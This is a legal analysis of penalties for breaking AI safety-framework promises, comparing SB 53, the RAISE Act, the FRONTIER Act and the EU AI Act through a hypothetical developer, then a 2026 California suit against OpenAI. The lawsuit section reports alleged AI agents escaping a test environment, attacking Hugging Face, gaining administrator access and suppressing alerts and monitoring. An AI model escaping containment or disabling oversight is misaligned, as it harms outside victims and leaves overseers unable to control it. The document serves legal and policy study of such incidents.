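The committee's example of an unknowing, harmless violation was publishing a required report late. A developer would have owed nothing for its first violation of that kind if it fixed the problem within 30 days of the attorney general's notice. Publishing the missing document after the deadline would have counted as a fix.

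The risk column covers much more than catastrophes, because a material risk of a single death or serious injury would have been enough. Against Larkfield, the attorney general could have shown that an unmonitored model with access to factory machinery could badly hurt someone, instead of arguing over whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of a billion-dollar disaster is material. She would still have needed to show that the violation created the risk.

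The draft didn't define "knowing", so the disputes about willful blindness and combined knowledge would still have arisen. But its structure suggests that a company had to know only of the breach, not of the risk. One paragraph refers to a knowing violation that creates no material risk, so "knowing" can't refer to the risk there. A court would normally give the word the same meaning in the next paragraph. Moss's belief that the other safeguards would stop every attack therefore probably wouldn't have kept Larkfield out of the highest tier.

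Larkfield committed three breaches: it left the monitor off, claimed that the monitor was on, and reported the accident late. Under the draft, it could have owed at most $20,000 if all three were unknowing and harmless and it fixed the first in time. The maximum would have been $21 million if all three were knowing and dangerous and the second and third counted as repeats.

A scale like this makes penalties easier to predict, but the maximum can depend heavily on a single disputed fact. If the missing monitor clearly created a material risk of injury, the maximum penalty for that breach could be $100,000 or $1 million, depending on whether Moss had opened one email. The state would have had little reason to sue over violations at the bottom of the scale. Running a courtroom costs California about $1,000 an hour, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), so a two-day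 trial over a late report could have cost the courts more than the company could owe.

### Why the final law has a single ceiling

By 5 September, the bill no longer contained the penalty scale. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis titled *SB 53*, dated 11 September 2025, lists the changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removing the yearly audits, and raising the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

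The September analysis doesn't explain why legislators dropped the tiers as well as the top figure. They may have thought a judge could consider knowledge and risk without tiers. The enacted clause, which Morrison Foerster (2025) reproduces, sets a penalty "in an amount dependent upon the severity of the violation", up to $1 million per violation.

California's maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation. The $10 million figure in the July analysis never became law. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told his colleagues that it would "establish a penalty of $1 million per violation", according to a transcript published by CalMatters. McGuireWoods (2025) describes it more precisely as a penalty of up to that amount, so a violation can carry a smaller penalty.

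The change helped the worst offenders most, cutting the maximum penalty for a developer that knowingly endangers people for the second time from $10 million to $1 million. It also raised the maximum for a developer that publishes a document late by mistake from $10,000 to $1 million, and that developer has no right to fix the problem first. A sensible judge would impose far less than $1 million for a late document, but the statute no longer requires this.

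The enacted law also changes what the attorney general has to prove. She can ask for $1 million without proving knowledge or risk, whereas the draft required her to prove both to reach its highest tier. She can still use any evidence of either to argue that the violation was severe.

### What counts as one violation

The penalty ceiling applies per violation, so the maximum total depends on how many violations a court finds. SB 53 doesn't define "violation". Larkfield's missing monitor could be one violation, 30 if each of the 30 days counts separately, or thousands if each unmonitored customer does.

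California courts have been deciding how to count violations in consumer cases for decades. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), the state sued a company whose salespeople had lied while selling encyclopedias door to door. The Supreme Court of California counted violations by the number of people who heard the lies rather than the number of lies, so a salesman who told one person five lies had committed one violation.

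The most useful recent case is *People v. Johnson & Johnson*, which the California Court of Appeal decided in 2022. The attorney general had sued the company for hiding the risks of its pelvic mesh implants from doctors and patients. The trial judge found 275,195 violations, mostly by counting the misleading materials the company had circulated. He set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half the legal maximum, for a total of about $344 million.

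The Court of Appeal upheld most of the award but cut it to about $302 million. It removed the violations the trial judge had counted for sales representatives' conversations with doctors, because the state hadn't proved what the representatives said in them. It also explained that California courts decide how to count violations case by case, looking at the kind of violation, the number of victims and how often the defendant repeated the conduct.

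The attorney general can't simply copy this method in a case against Larkfield. Suppose 50,000 people read the false claim that monitoring was in place. At $1 million per reader, the maximum penalty would be $50 billion, 25 times Larkfield's yearly revenue. Counting every brochure makes sense when the penalty for each one is small, but a ceiling of $1 million per violation suggests that the legislators had a handful of large violations in mind.

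Counting violations by the day is a more serious possibility. The attorney general would argue that Larkfield had a new duty to monitor its customers each day and failed 30 times. She could add that courts must read SB 53 liberally. Larkfield would answer that when legislators want daily penalties, they write them into the law. California's 1986 initiative on toxic chemicals and the FRONTIER Act both impose daily penalties. Larkfield would probably win this argument, and the judge would then treat the 30 days as evidence of severity.

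If a missing monitor counts as one violation, Larkfield can owe at most $1 million for it, whether the gap lasts a month or a year. Once the company expects to pay the full amount, it has no further financial reason under this clause to restore the monitor quickly.

Larkfield might also try to reduce three violations to two by arguing that the missing monitor and the false claim about it were a single failure, which the state shouldn't penalize twice. But the company could have committed only one of the two breaches by launching without the monitor and admitting it. *Johnson & Johnson* supports the attorney general on this point too, because the court allowed separate penalties under two consumer laws for the same misleading materials.

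Counting violations by model seems more natural than counting them by day. If Larkfield had released three high-risk models and monitored none of them, it would have broken its promise three times, and a judge could easily find three violations.

### How a judge weighs severity

SB 53 tells the judge to match the penalty to the severity of the violation but lists no factors. A judge would probably borrow them from California's unfair competition law, which directs courts to consider:

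- the nature and seriousness of the misconduct;
- the number of violations;
- how persistent the misconduct was and how long it lasted;
- whether it was willful;
- the defendant's assets, liabilities and net worth.

Knowledge and catastrophic risk fit easily into this list as willfulness and seriousness. The judge weighs both as matters of degree, so he or she doesn't have to decide whether a risk was just above or below the statutory threshold. A violation that could have killed 40 people doesn't meet the definition of catastrophic risk, but it is more serious than one that could have killed nobody.

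Two versions of Larkfield's missing monitor show how much the facts can change the penalty. In the first, a faulty dashboard shows that the monitor is running. An engineer discovers the mistake on 5 March, and within an hour the company blocks the model's most dangerous uses and tells the state. In the second, Moss knows on 1 March that the monitor is off, tells his staff not to mention it to the legal department, and leaves the model fully available for 30 days. A judge might reasonably impose a penalty of $50,000 in the first version and $900,000 in the second. These figures are invented, since no published decision yet shows how a court would apply the clause.

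The accident would probably affect the penalty less than people expect. A broken wrist is a real injury, but the company might have been lucky that the model started a conveyor belt and not a furnace. If judges looked only at the harm that happened, two companies that took the same risk would pay very different amounts.

A judge could also consider what Larkfield did after the breach. Arlen and Kraakman argue for rewarding companies that investigate and report their own violations, and nothing in the clause prevents a judge from applying that argument here. But any reduction in the penalty can't be very large, because the maximum is $1 million.

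The company's wealth is the hardest factor to apply under a fixed ceiling. Courts consider it because a penalty that would ruin a corner shop might go unnoticed at a large corporation. Larkfield takes in $1 million in less than four and a half hours. The judge can consider that, but she can't set a penalty above the ceiling to account for it.

### The ban on excessive fines

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids excessive fines, and California's constitution has a similar ban. The US Supreme Court explained the federal test in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). A man had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without declaring it, and the government wanted to keep all of it. The money was lawfully his, and the only harm was that the government didn't know it was leaving the country. The Court held that taking the whole sum would be grossly disproportionate to the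 offense.

In 2005, California's Supreme Court applied that test to a civil penalty against R.J. Reynolds, a tobacco company that had given away cigarettes at public events. The court identified four considerations: how blameworthy the defendant was, how the penalty compares with the harm, how it compares with the penalties under similar laws, and whether the defendant can pay.

Larkfield would struggle to show that $3 million is excessive. The sum is 0.15 percent of its yearly revenue, and the breach concerned a model that Larkfield itself rated high-risk. In *Johnson & Johnson*, the court upheld a $302 million penalty against the same challenge, partly because the company was worth about $70 billion.

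Daily penalties are more vulnerable to constitutional challenge. In *Hale v. Morgan* (1978), a landlord cut off a tenant's utilities, and the law required him to pay $100 for every day they stayed off. The total reached $17,300. California's Supreme Court held that the penalty was unconstitutional on those facts, largely because it was mandatory and could grow without limit, and the judge had no power to reduce it. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of $1 million a day is instead a maximum, so a judge could keep the total reasonable.

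The ban therefore matters mainly as a limit on counting violations too aggressively. If the attorney general asked for $1 million for each of 50,000 readers, the judge would have a second, constitutional reason to refuse.

### Larkfield's maximum under each law

Suppose that the attorney general proves all three breaches and that the computing power used to train the model cost $500 million. Larkfield's revenue last year was $2 billion.

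| Law or bill | Maximum civil penalty or fine | Larkfield's ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $3 million |
| New York RAISE Act, final text | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million or $7 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $30 million or $70 million |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (bill) | $1 million per violation per day | $82 million |
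| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $50 million for one violation |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $60 million |

These are maximum penalties based on assumed facts, and a court would usually award less. The laws also impose different duties, so the same conduct wouldn't necessarily violate all of them.

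New York has two possible maximum penalties because its act doesn't define a later violation. If the term means a violation that happens after a court has already penalized the company, all three of Larkfield's breaches are first violations, and the maximum is $3 million. If it means any violation after the first in time, the maximum is $7 million, with $1 million for the first breach and $3 million for each of the other two. The $3 million reading seems fairer, because a higher penalty for repeat offenders usually punishes a company for ignoring a warning, and nobody had warned Larkfield. The Legislature's original amounts, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared with SB 53's, were ten times as large for both first and later violations.

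Illinois could penalize Larkfield only for the false claim and the late report, because its framework duty doesn't begin until 2028.

The FRONTIER Act allows a much larger penalty because it counts each day of a violation separately. Larkfield left its monitor off and its false claim online for 30 days each. It also filed its incident report 22 days after the federal bill's 72-hour deadline. Together these make 82 violation-days, for a maximum penalty of $82 million. If the bill used California's deadline, the report would be 10 days late, and the maximum would be $70 million for 70 violation-days.

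That figure applies only if Larkfield knew its claim about the monitor was false. Otherwise, the bill's ban on knowing misstatements wouldn't apply, and the ceiling would fall to $52 million. Larkfield could also argue that it made the statement once, on release day, and didn't repeat it by leaving the page online.

The bill's highest civil penalty, for violating an emergency order, is up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. If the Secretary of Commerce had ordered Larkfield on 5 March to suspend the model, and the company had kept it running through 30 March, the maximum penalty for those 26 days would be $260 million. At the low end, the bill's text, posted by Rep. Trahan's office, sets a penalty of $10,000 a day for a large developer that operates a frontier model without registering.

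SB 1047 used a different measure. Its penalties applied when a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The attorney general would have had to connect the broken wrist to a violation of one of that bill's own duties. The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10 percent of $500 million, or $50 million. Two later violations could have added $150 million each.

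Tying the penalty to training cost makes it larger for larger models, which makes sense if larger models are more dangerous. But training gets cheaper over time. A competitor that trained an equally capable model for $50 million would face a maximum penalty of $5 million for a first violation, although the danger to the public would be the same. SB 1047 would also have covered companies that rent out computing power, with penalties of $50,000 for a first offense and $100,000 for later ones. It would also have let the attorney general ask for punitive damages.

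Article 101 of the EU AI Act instead ties the maximum fine to the company's turnover, setting it at 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher. Larkfield, with $2 billion in turnover, would face up to $60 million, and a developer with $20 billion would face up to $600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with less than €500 million in turnover. The Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, so a dashboard fault that nobody could have spotted shouldn't lead to a fine. It must also consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement.

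The European figure is the least certain, because the AI Act doesn't directly require developers to keep every promise in their own frameworks. It requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission could argue that running a high-risk model without its planned monitor broke the duty to reduce risks, but that would be a harder case to make than California's, where the attorney general only has to compare the promise with the server logs.

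### Whether breaking the promise would pay

Suppose the new model earns Larkfield $1 million in profit a day. Waiting 30 days for the monitor would cost the company $30 million, and it might also lose some customers to competitors.

Launching early exposes Larkfield to penalties for the missing monitor and the false claim. The late incident report came from a separate decision, so it doesn't belong in this calculation. The ceiling is then $2 million in California and $60 million under the FRONTIER Act. If the state has a 1 in 4 chance of finding out and always wins the maximum, the average costs are:

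- California: 1/4 × $2 million = $500,000;
- FRONTIER Act: 1/4 × $60 million = $15 million.

A company that cared only about money would launch early in both cases. In California it would do so even if it were certain to get caught, because the $2 million penalty is much less than the $30 million gain. Under the FRONTIER Act, launching early is no longer profitable if the chance of detection is above 1 in 2. The same is true under the EU's $60 million ceiling.

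Larkfield could profit from the breach in California even if it disclosed it. If the company announced on 1 March that its monitor wasn't ready, it would avoid the penalty for a false statement, and the attorney general would certainly learn of the breach. In California it would owe at most $1 million and keep the other $29 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would owe up to $1 million for each day on which it earned $1 million, so the maximum penalty would leave it with no gain.

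The difference between fixed and proportional penalties grows with company size. A developer ten times Larkfield's size might make $300 million by launching a month early. California's ceiling would still be $2 million, while the EU's would rise to $600 million, so a 1 in 2 chance of detection would still cancel out the gain.

The real chance of detection is unknown, but California isn't planning a large enforcement effort. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and outside consultants, at about $2 million a year, and said it couldn't absorb that cost without new funding. The estimate also included running the incident-reporting system, which the final law assigned to the Office of Emergency Services. Eight people can investigate an employee's complaint, but they can't routinely check that every developer's safeguards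 are switched on.

A penalty can also be judged against the harm a violation causes, rather than the violator's gain. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a penalty should equal that harm divided by the chance of catching the violator. If Larkfield is caught one time in four, it should pay four times the harm each time it is caught, so that its average payment per violation equals the harm.

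By that measure, California's ceiling might be high enough. With the earlier estimates, 30 days without the monitor added about $74,000 of expected loss. Dividing that by 1/4 gives a penalty of about $296,000, well under $1 million. If the risk were ten times larger, the penalty would be about $3 million, more than the $2 million California could charge for the missing monitor and the false claim together.

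Those estimates assumed a disaster that just exceeds $1 billion, but the worst ones could be far larger. If the same tenfold increase in risk applied to a $100 billion disaster, the added expected loss over 30 days would be about $7.4 million, and the right penalty would be nearly $30 million. California's ceiling is therefore least adequate for the most serious risks, which the law exists to address. A company with only a few billion dollars also couldn't pay for a $100 billion disaster afterward, so the law has to rely more on penalties imposed before one happens.

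Becker's approach also implies that society might be better off if Larkfield launched early, provided that doing so earns $30 million and adds only $74,000 of expected harm. But part of the $30 million may be sales taken from competitors, which benefits only Larkfield. And if the risk estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the loss falls on people who had no say in the decision.

Defenders of the low ceilings reply that the penalty is only one of the costs of getting caught. A lawsuit by the attorney general would be public, and hospitals and banks might hesitate to buy a model from a company that lied about monitoring it. Losing 1 percent of its revenue for a year would cost Larkfield $20 million, ten times the maximum penalty for the missing monitor and the false claim. This argument is strong when a company's customers are cautious, but weaker when its model is so far ahead that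 they have no good alternative.

A court order could also cost more than the penalty. If a judge required Larkfield to withdraw the model until the monitor worked, the company would lose the $1 million a day in profit it had hoped to gain. The FRONTIER Act expressly allows such injunctions. SB 53's penalty clause doesn't mention them, so California's attorney general would probably have to rely on other law. An injunction would also have to come quickly, because Larkfield's monitor was working after 30 days and few lawsuits make much progress in that time.

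A lawsuit also involves discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Moss's messages might reveal other broken promises, and an injured person could use those messages in a claim for damages, which the $1 million ceiling does not limit. Executives may be much less willing to let the state's lawyers read their email than to pay $2 million.

Bad publicity, injunctions and discovery all require somebody outside the company to find out first, so a low chance of detection weakens them along with the penalty. But Larkfield's engineers already know that the monitor is off, and some of them may refuse to work on the launch, or leave for a competitor, long before the attorney general hears about it.

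## California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the company's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. No other state had yet sued over the attack, according to *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters story in Hindustan Times. Bonta alleges unfair competition and public nuisance under California laws that apply to every business and long predate frontier models. The state hasn't yet had to prove these allegations.

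The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business. The state also lists 100 "Does", placeholders for people or companies it may identify later.

### What the state alleges

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately leaves them out during training and experiments. This may be justified, because a company may need to see what a model can do without safeguards. Carmakers also have to crash cars to test them, but they do so away from pedestrians. Bonta objects that OpenAI ran dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

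Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it strictly controlled and constantly monitored these tests. In the weeks before the attack, according to the state, the company "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already escaped. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta treats that as evidence of poor monitoring.

The state also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state further alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

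Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but the others may not all have been similar attacks, since an agent that opened one forbidden web page might also count as a loss of control. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks.

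### Unfair competition

California's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The state needs to prove only one of the three and, despite the law's name, doesn't have to show that a competitor was harmed.

A practice is fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive members of the public. The state doesn't have to show that anyone believed a statement or lost money because of it. Suppose OpenAI told customers that its test environments were secure, and a reasonable customer would have taken this to mean that agents couldn't reach the internet. The state could win even if everyone at OpenAI believed the statement. SB 53, by contrast, excuses a false statement that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

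Under the Unfair Competition Law, a business practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law. A restaurant that dumps grease into a river, for example, violates both a pollution law and the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organizations' systems without authorization. If he relies on a computer-crime statute to show that this was unlawful, he will have to prove whatever mental state that statute requires.

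"Unfair" is the vaguest of the three terms. California courts have used several legal tests for it, including one that weighs the harm a practice causes against its usefulness. OpenAI could argue that testing dangerous models is very useful because it reveals their abilities before customers get them. The state can accept this and still compare tests in a secure environment with the same tests in a leaky one, since the public doesn't seem to have gained anything from the leak.

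A judge will decide this claim without a jury. California's Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that there is no right to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law.

### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as breathing clean air or using a road. In California it must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. The usual example is a factory that covers a town in smoke. Courts decide whether the interference is unreasonable by weighing its seriousness against the social value of what the defendant is doing.

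Bonta alleges that OpenAI interfered with Californians' use of their property by disrupting local organizations and services. OpenAI will probably ask which Californians were affected and how many, since Hugging Face is only one company and the Australian government is outside California.

The state can answer that the nuisance is the continuing danger. Bonta argues in the complaint that a future loss of control could threaten anything that relies on a computer or an internet connection. Courts have sometimes accepted this kind of argument. Storing a large quantity of gunpowder beside houses, for example, can be a nuisance before anything explodes. But a judge may find Bonta's theory too broad, because it includes nearly everyone with a computer, whereas the neighbors of a gunpowder store are easy to identify.

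Courts disagree about how far public nuisance should extend beyond traditional cases such as smoke and gunpowder. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), the California Court of Appeal upheld much of a judgment that required Sherwin-Williams and two other companies to pay for removing lead paint from homes. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, holding that nuisance law doesn't cover making and selling lawful products.

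OpenAI could cite the Oklahoma decision, but it doesn't bind a California court, and the two cases aren't very similar. A drug company loses control of a pill once it sells it, while OpenAI was running the agents on its own systems when they attacked Hugging Face. In that respect, OpenAI is more like the factory than the drug company.

### Why the state alleges knowledge

Bonta alleges in the first sentence of his introduction that OpenAI acted "knowingly", although he can win the unfair competition claim without proving it.

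One likely reason is the nuisance claim. The lead paint case depended partly on whether the companies had promoted their paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. A court might not require knowledge from a defendant whose own machines did the damage, since a factory can be a nuisance even if its owner doesn't know where the smoke goes. But if the judge follows the paint case closely, Bonta will need to prove that OpenAI knew about the danger.

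Knowledge can also increase the penalty, because the Unfair Competition Law requires a judge to consider willfulness, among other factors. For 1,000 violations, a judge might impose $500 each ($500,000 in total) if OpenAI was careless, but the maximum of $2,500 each ($2.5 million in total) if it knew what it was doing.

Proof that a company knew its safeguards were inadequate and carried on also helps the state get a court order, because such a company is more likely to do so again. A company that made an honest mistake may only need to learn about it.

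The allegation also counters the obvious defense that nobody could have predicted what the agents did. Many people would hesitate to blame the company if that were true, so Bonta rejects "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and calls the attack entirely foreseeable, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

The knowledge Bonta alleges is narrower than the word "knowingly" might suggest. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and unpredictable and deliberately left out safeguards. He doesn't allege in his introduction that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. His phrase "ignored or missed" also covers different states of mind. An engineer who saw a warning and closed it may have known about the escape or been willfully blind to it, but one who missed the warning was careless at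 most.

The state's evidence includes OpenAI's own warnings, over nearly a decade, that AI could carry out cyberattacks. Those warnings help to prove that the company understood the general risk, but they don't prove that it knew this particular environment was insecure. Similarly, a swimming pool owner who puts up a sign about drowning may not know that the latch on his gate is broken.

Some of the evidence dates from early October, when OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Broadband Breakfast. That report is weak evidence of what OpenAI knew in July, but it would be much stronger evidence in a dispute about a test in November.

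### Whether the state relies on SB 53

The title page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute but not SB 53. News reports describe the same two claims. SB 53 therefore doesn't appear to be a separate claim, and Bonta doesn't seem to be asking for SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The state could still use a breach of SB 53 as the unlawful practice in its first claim. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles a breach of SB 53's requirement that a developer comply with its published framework. But only that framework is binding under SB 53, and an internal policy isn't necessarily part of it.

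Bonta left out SB 53, a law written for companies like OpenAI, perhaps partly because it fits the facts badly. Under the act, a loss of control must be reported only if someone is hurt, whereas the state's main allegations concern computers and data. OpenAI may not have had to report any of the 80 cases, unless one involved the kind of deception that the act covers.

The state may also lack the evidence to prove that OpenAI violated its framework. Bonta would have to compare a specific promise with records of what the company did, and he says OpenAI has withheld detailed information about the incidents. He could ask to add an SB 53 claim later if the records support one.

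The older laws also offer more remedies. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money, while the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law both allow a judge to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models. The older laws are also harder for Congress or the president to override, because they aren't specific to AI. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would displace much of SB 53 but leave generally applicable laws in place.

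If Bonta has left SB 53 out of the case, the state gives up that law's higher penalties. The maximum penalty for one SB 53 violation equals the maximum for 400 violations of the Unfair Competition Law, so proving that OpenAI broke a single promise in its framework could bring a larger penalty than proving all 80 losses of control.

### How the number of violations sets the penalty

California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK, which is the most the Unfair Competition Law normally allows. At that rate, a defendant could owe up to $2.5 million for 1,000 violations and $2.5 billion for 1 million.

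The sum therefore depends mostly on what the judge decides to count. The law doesn't define a violation, and California courts choose a method to suit the facts, as they did in the encyclopedia and pelvic mesh cases. In *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), a case about misleading price comparisons on a retailer's website, the court based the penalty on the number of days, and it came to about $6.8 million.

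The table applies several possible methods to OpenAI. The year online and the customer numbers are invented, and the 700 agents are alleged.

| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum for one defendant | Maximum for both named defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each day that a misleading statement stayed online for a year | 365 | $912,500 | $1.825 million |
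| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Each of 1,000 customers who saw a misleading statement | 1,000 | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| Each of 1 million customers who saw one | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

The last column applies only if the state proves that the foundation and the company each committed the violations.

The counting method also affects which part of the case is worth the most. If the judge counts incidents, the penalty for the attacks would be negligible for OpenAI, but if he counts customers, the penalty for the misleading statements could be enormous. The state therefore has a strong financial reason to concentrate on the statements, even though the attacks made the case famous.

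If the judge counts customers, Bonta will have to show how many people the statements reached. A claim on the subscription page probably reached most customers, but a sentence deep in a technical report might have reached only a few thousand specialists.

A large number of violations wouldn't necessarily lead to a large penalty. The judge has to impose a penalty for each violation but can choose any amount up to $2,500. A million violations at $5 each would total $5 million. OpenAI could also argue that a penalty in the billions would violate the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

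### Changing how OpenAI tests, and taking its profits

An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, may matter more to OpenAI than the penalty. A company that disobeys one can be held in contempt of court. California wants an injunction that would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

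To write that order, a judge would have to decide what counts as secure. An order to test models safely would be too vague to enforce, while an order to disconnect every test computer from the internet would be clear but might block legitimate research and could become outdated within months. California's legislators mostly avoided this kind of technical judgment when they chose a disclosure law. The judge could make the decision easier by holding OpenAI to its own stated precautions and having an outside expert check them.

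To get an order against OpenAI before trial, Bonta has to ask for a preliminary injunction. California law makes this easier for the government than for most plaintiffs. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if a statute specifically provides for injunctions and the government shows that it will probably win, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm. OpenAI might argue that a halt to testing would do such harm by putting it far behind its competitors.

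The state also wants restitution and disgorgement. Restitution would return money to the people OpenAI took it from, such as customers who bought a subscription because of a misleading claim about safety. Disgorgement would make OpenAI surrender profits from the misconduct, even if those profits didn't come from the victims. In *Korea Supply Co. v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), California's Supreme Court refused to let a private plaintiff use the Unfair Competition Law to obtain disgorgement of that kind, but the Legislature has since allowed the attorney general to do so.

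Disgorgement could make up for SB 53's low penalty cap. Larkfield stood to make $30 million by launching a month early and faced a maximum penalty of $2 million. If a court could also take the $30 million, the company would have no financial reason to launch early unless it expected not to get caught.

But the profits in OpenAI's case are much harder to identify. The agents were running on experimental models in a test, and no customer was paying for their work. If a secure environment would have cost $20 million, the state could argue that OpenAI saved that amount by not building it. The state could also argue that the careless tests helped OpenAI release a profitable model sooner. OpenAI would answer that its customers paid for a useful product and that its profits had nothing to do with the escape.

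### The dispute over the subpoenas

California Attorney General Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September as part of a wider inquiry into incidents involving the company's models, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said at the time that the company looked forward to continuing to work with the office.

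By November, Bonta was alleging that OpenAI had "thwarted" his investigation. He said it had answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and had refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively and would continue to.

OpenAI may have had good reasons for some of the redactions. A detailed account of how an agent broke into a hospital's network, for example, would help criminals. But that risk is a reason to give the information to the state confidentially rather than withhold it. The company could also point out that the state sued less than two months after serving the September subpoena, which left little time to review records of more than 80 incidents.

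OpenAI's own promises make its position more awkward. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to lean towards transparency even when unsure whether an incident was significant. Bonta will probably quote that promise alongside the redacted pages.

The lawsuit also lets the state seek the records through discovery, and a judge can decide whether a redaction is justified. The most important records may be from the weeks before the attack. They could show whether an engineer saw that agents were escaping, and whom he told.

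### OpenAI's answer and likely defenses

Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

Some evidence supports the point about the industry. Johnson reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. If its competitors use the same weak methods, OpenAI can argue that it was no more careless than they were.

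But the argument is a weak legal defense. A driver usually can't escape a speeding ticket by pointing out that the car in front was going just as fast. Following common practice can help show that a company behaved reasonably, but a whole industry can be careless. Bonta also said in September that his office was examining Anthropic, a competitor, as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

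The published reports could help OpenAI more when the judge decides on remedies. If the company has already fixed its test environments, it can argue that an injunction would achieve nothing. The state would answer that it can't tell whether the problem is fixed until it learns about all the incidents. The dates of the attacks will matter to both sides, because an attack that happened after OpenAI strengthened its safeguards would damage its case far more than an earlier one that it found late. Bonta says that similar attacks have come to light since July, but at least one of them, involving the Australian websites, allegedly happened in June.

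Strengthening the safeguards shouldn't count against OpenAI. California's rules of evidence generally bar a plaintiff from using later repairs to prove earlier fault, so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. OpenAI's published descriptions of what went wrong may not get the same protection.

OpenAI hasn't set out its full legal defense in public, but it will probably argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. It called the incident "unprecedented", and Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the victim, said it felt "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state can reply that an event can be both unprecedented and foreseeable. If someone drives onto a frozen lake in April when the ice is already cracking, they can foresee falling through even if nobody has before. The state has to prove that there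 were similar warning signs at OpenAI.

OpenAI will also scrutinize the wording of each safety statement. A court might treat a vague promise of "robust" monitoring as ordinary boasting, but a claim that somebody was watching the tests at all times is factual, and the state could check it against the logs. OpenAI might add that its blog posts about safety contribute to public debate, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than advertising. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), however, California's Supreme Court held that Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, which receives less protection.

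### Florida's case, and where both cases stand

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, over ChatGPT's effects on its users. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, put speed and profit ahead of users' safety and released a product that encourages self-harm and violence. The case has not gone to trial.

The Florida complaint has ten counts, including negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and names Altman personally, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state seeks damages, disgorgement and up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure.

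Florida has also asked for an injunction. No ruling on the request is publicly known, so it appears to be pending. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, claiming that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others.

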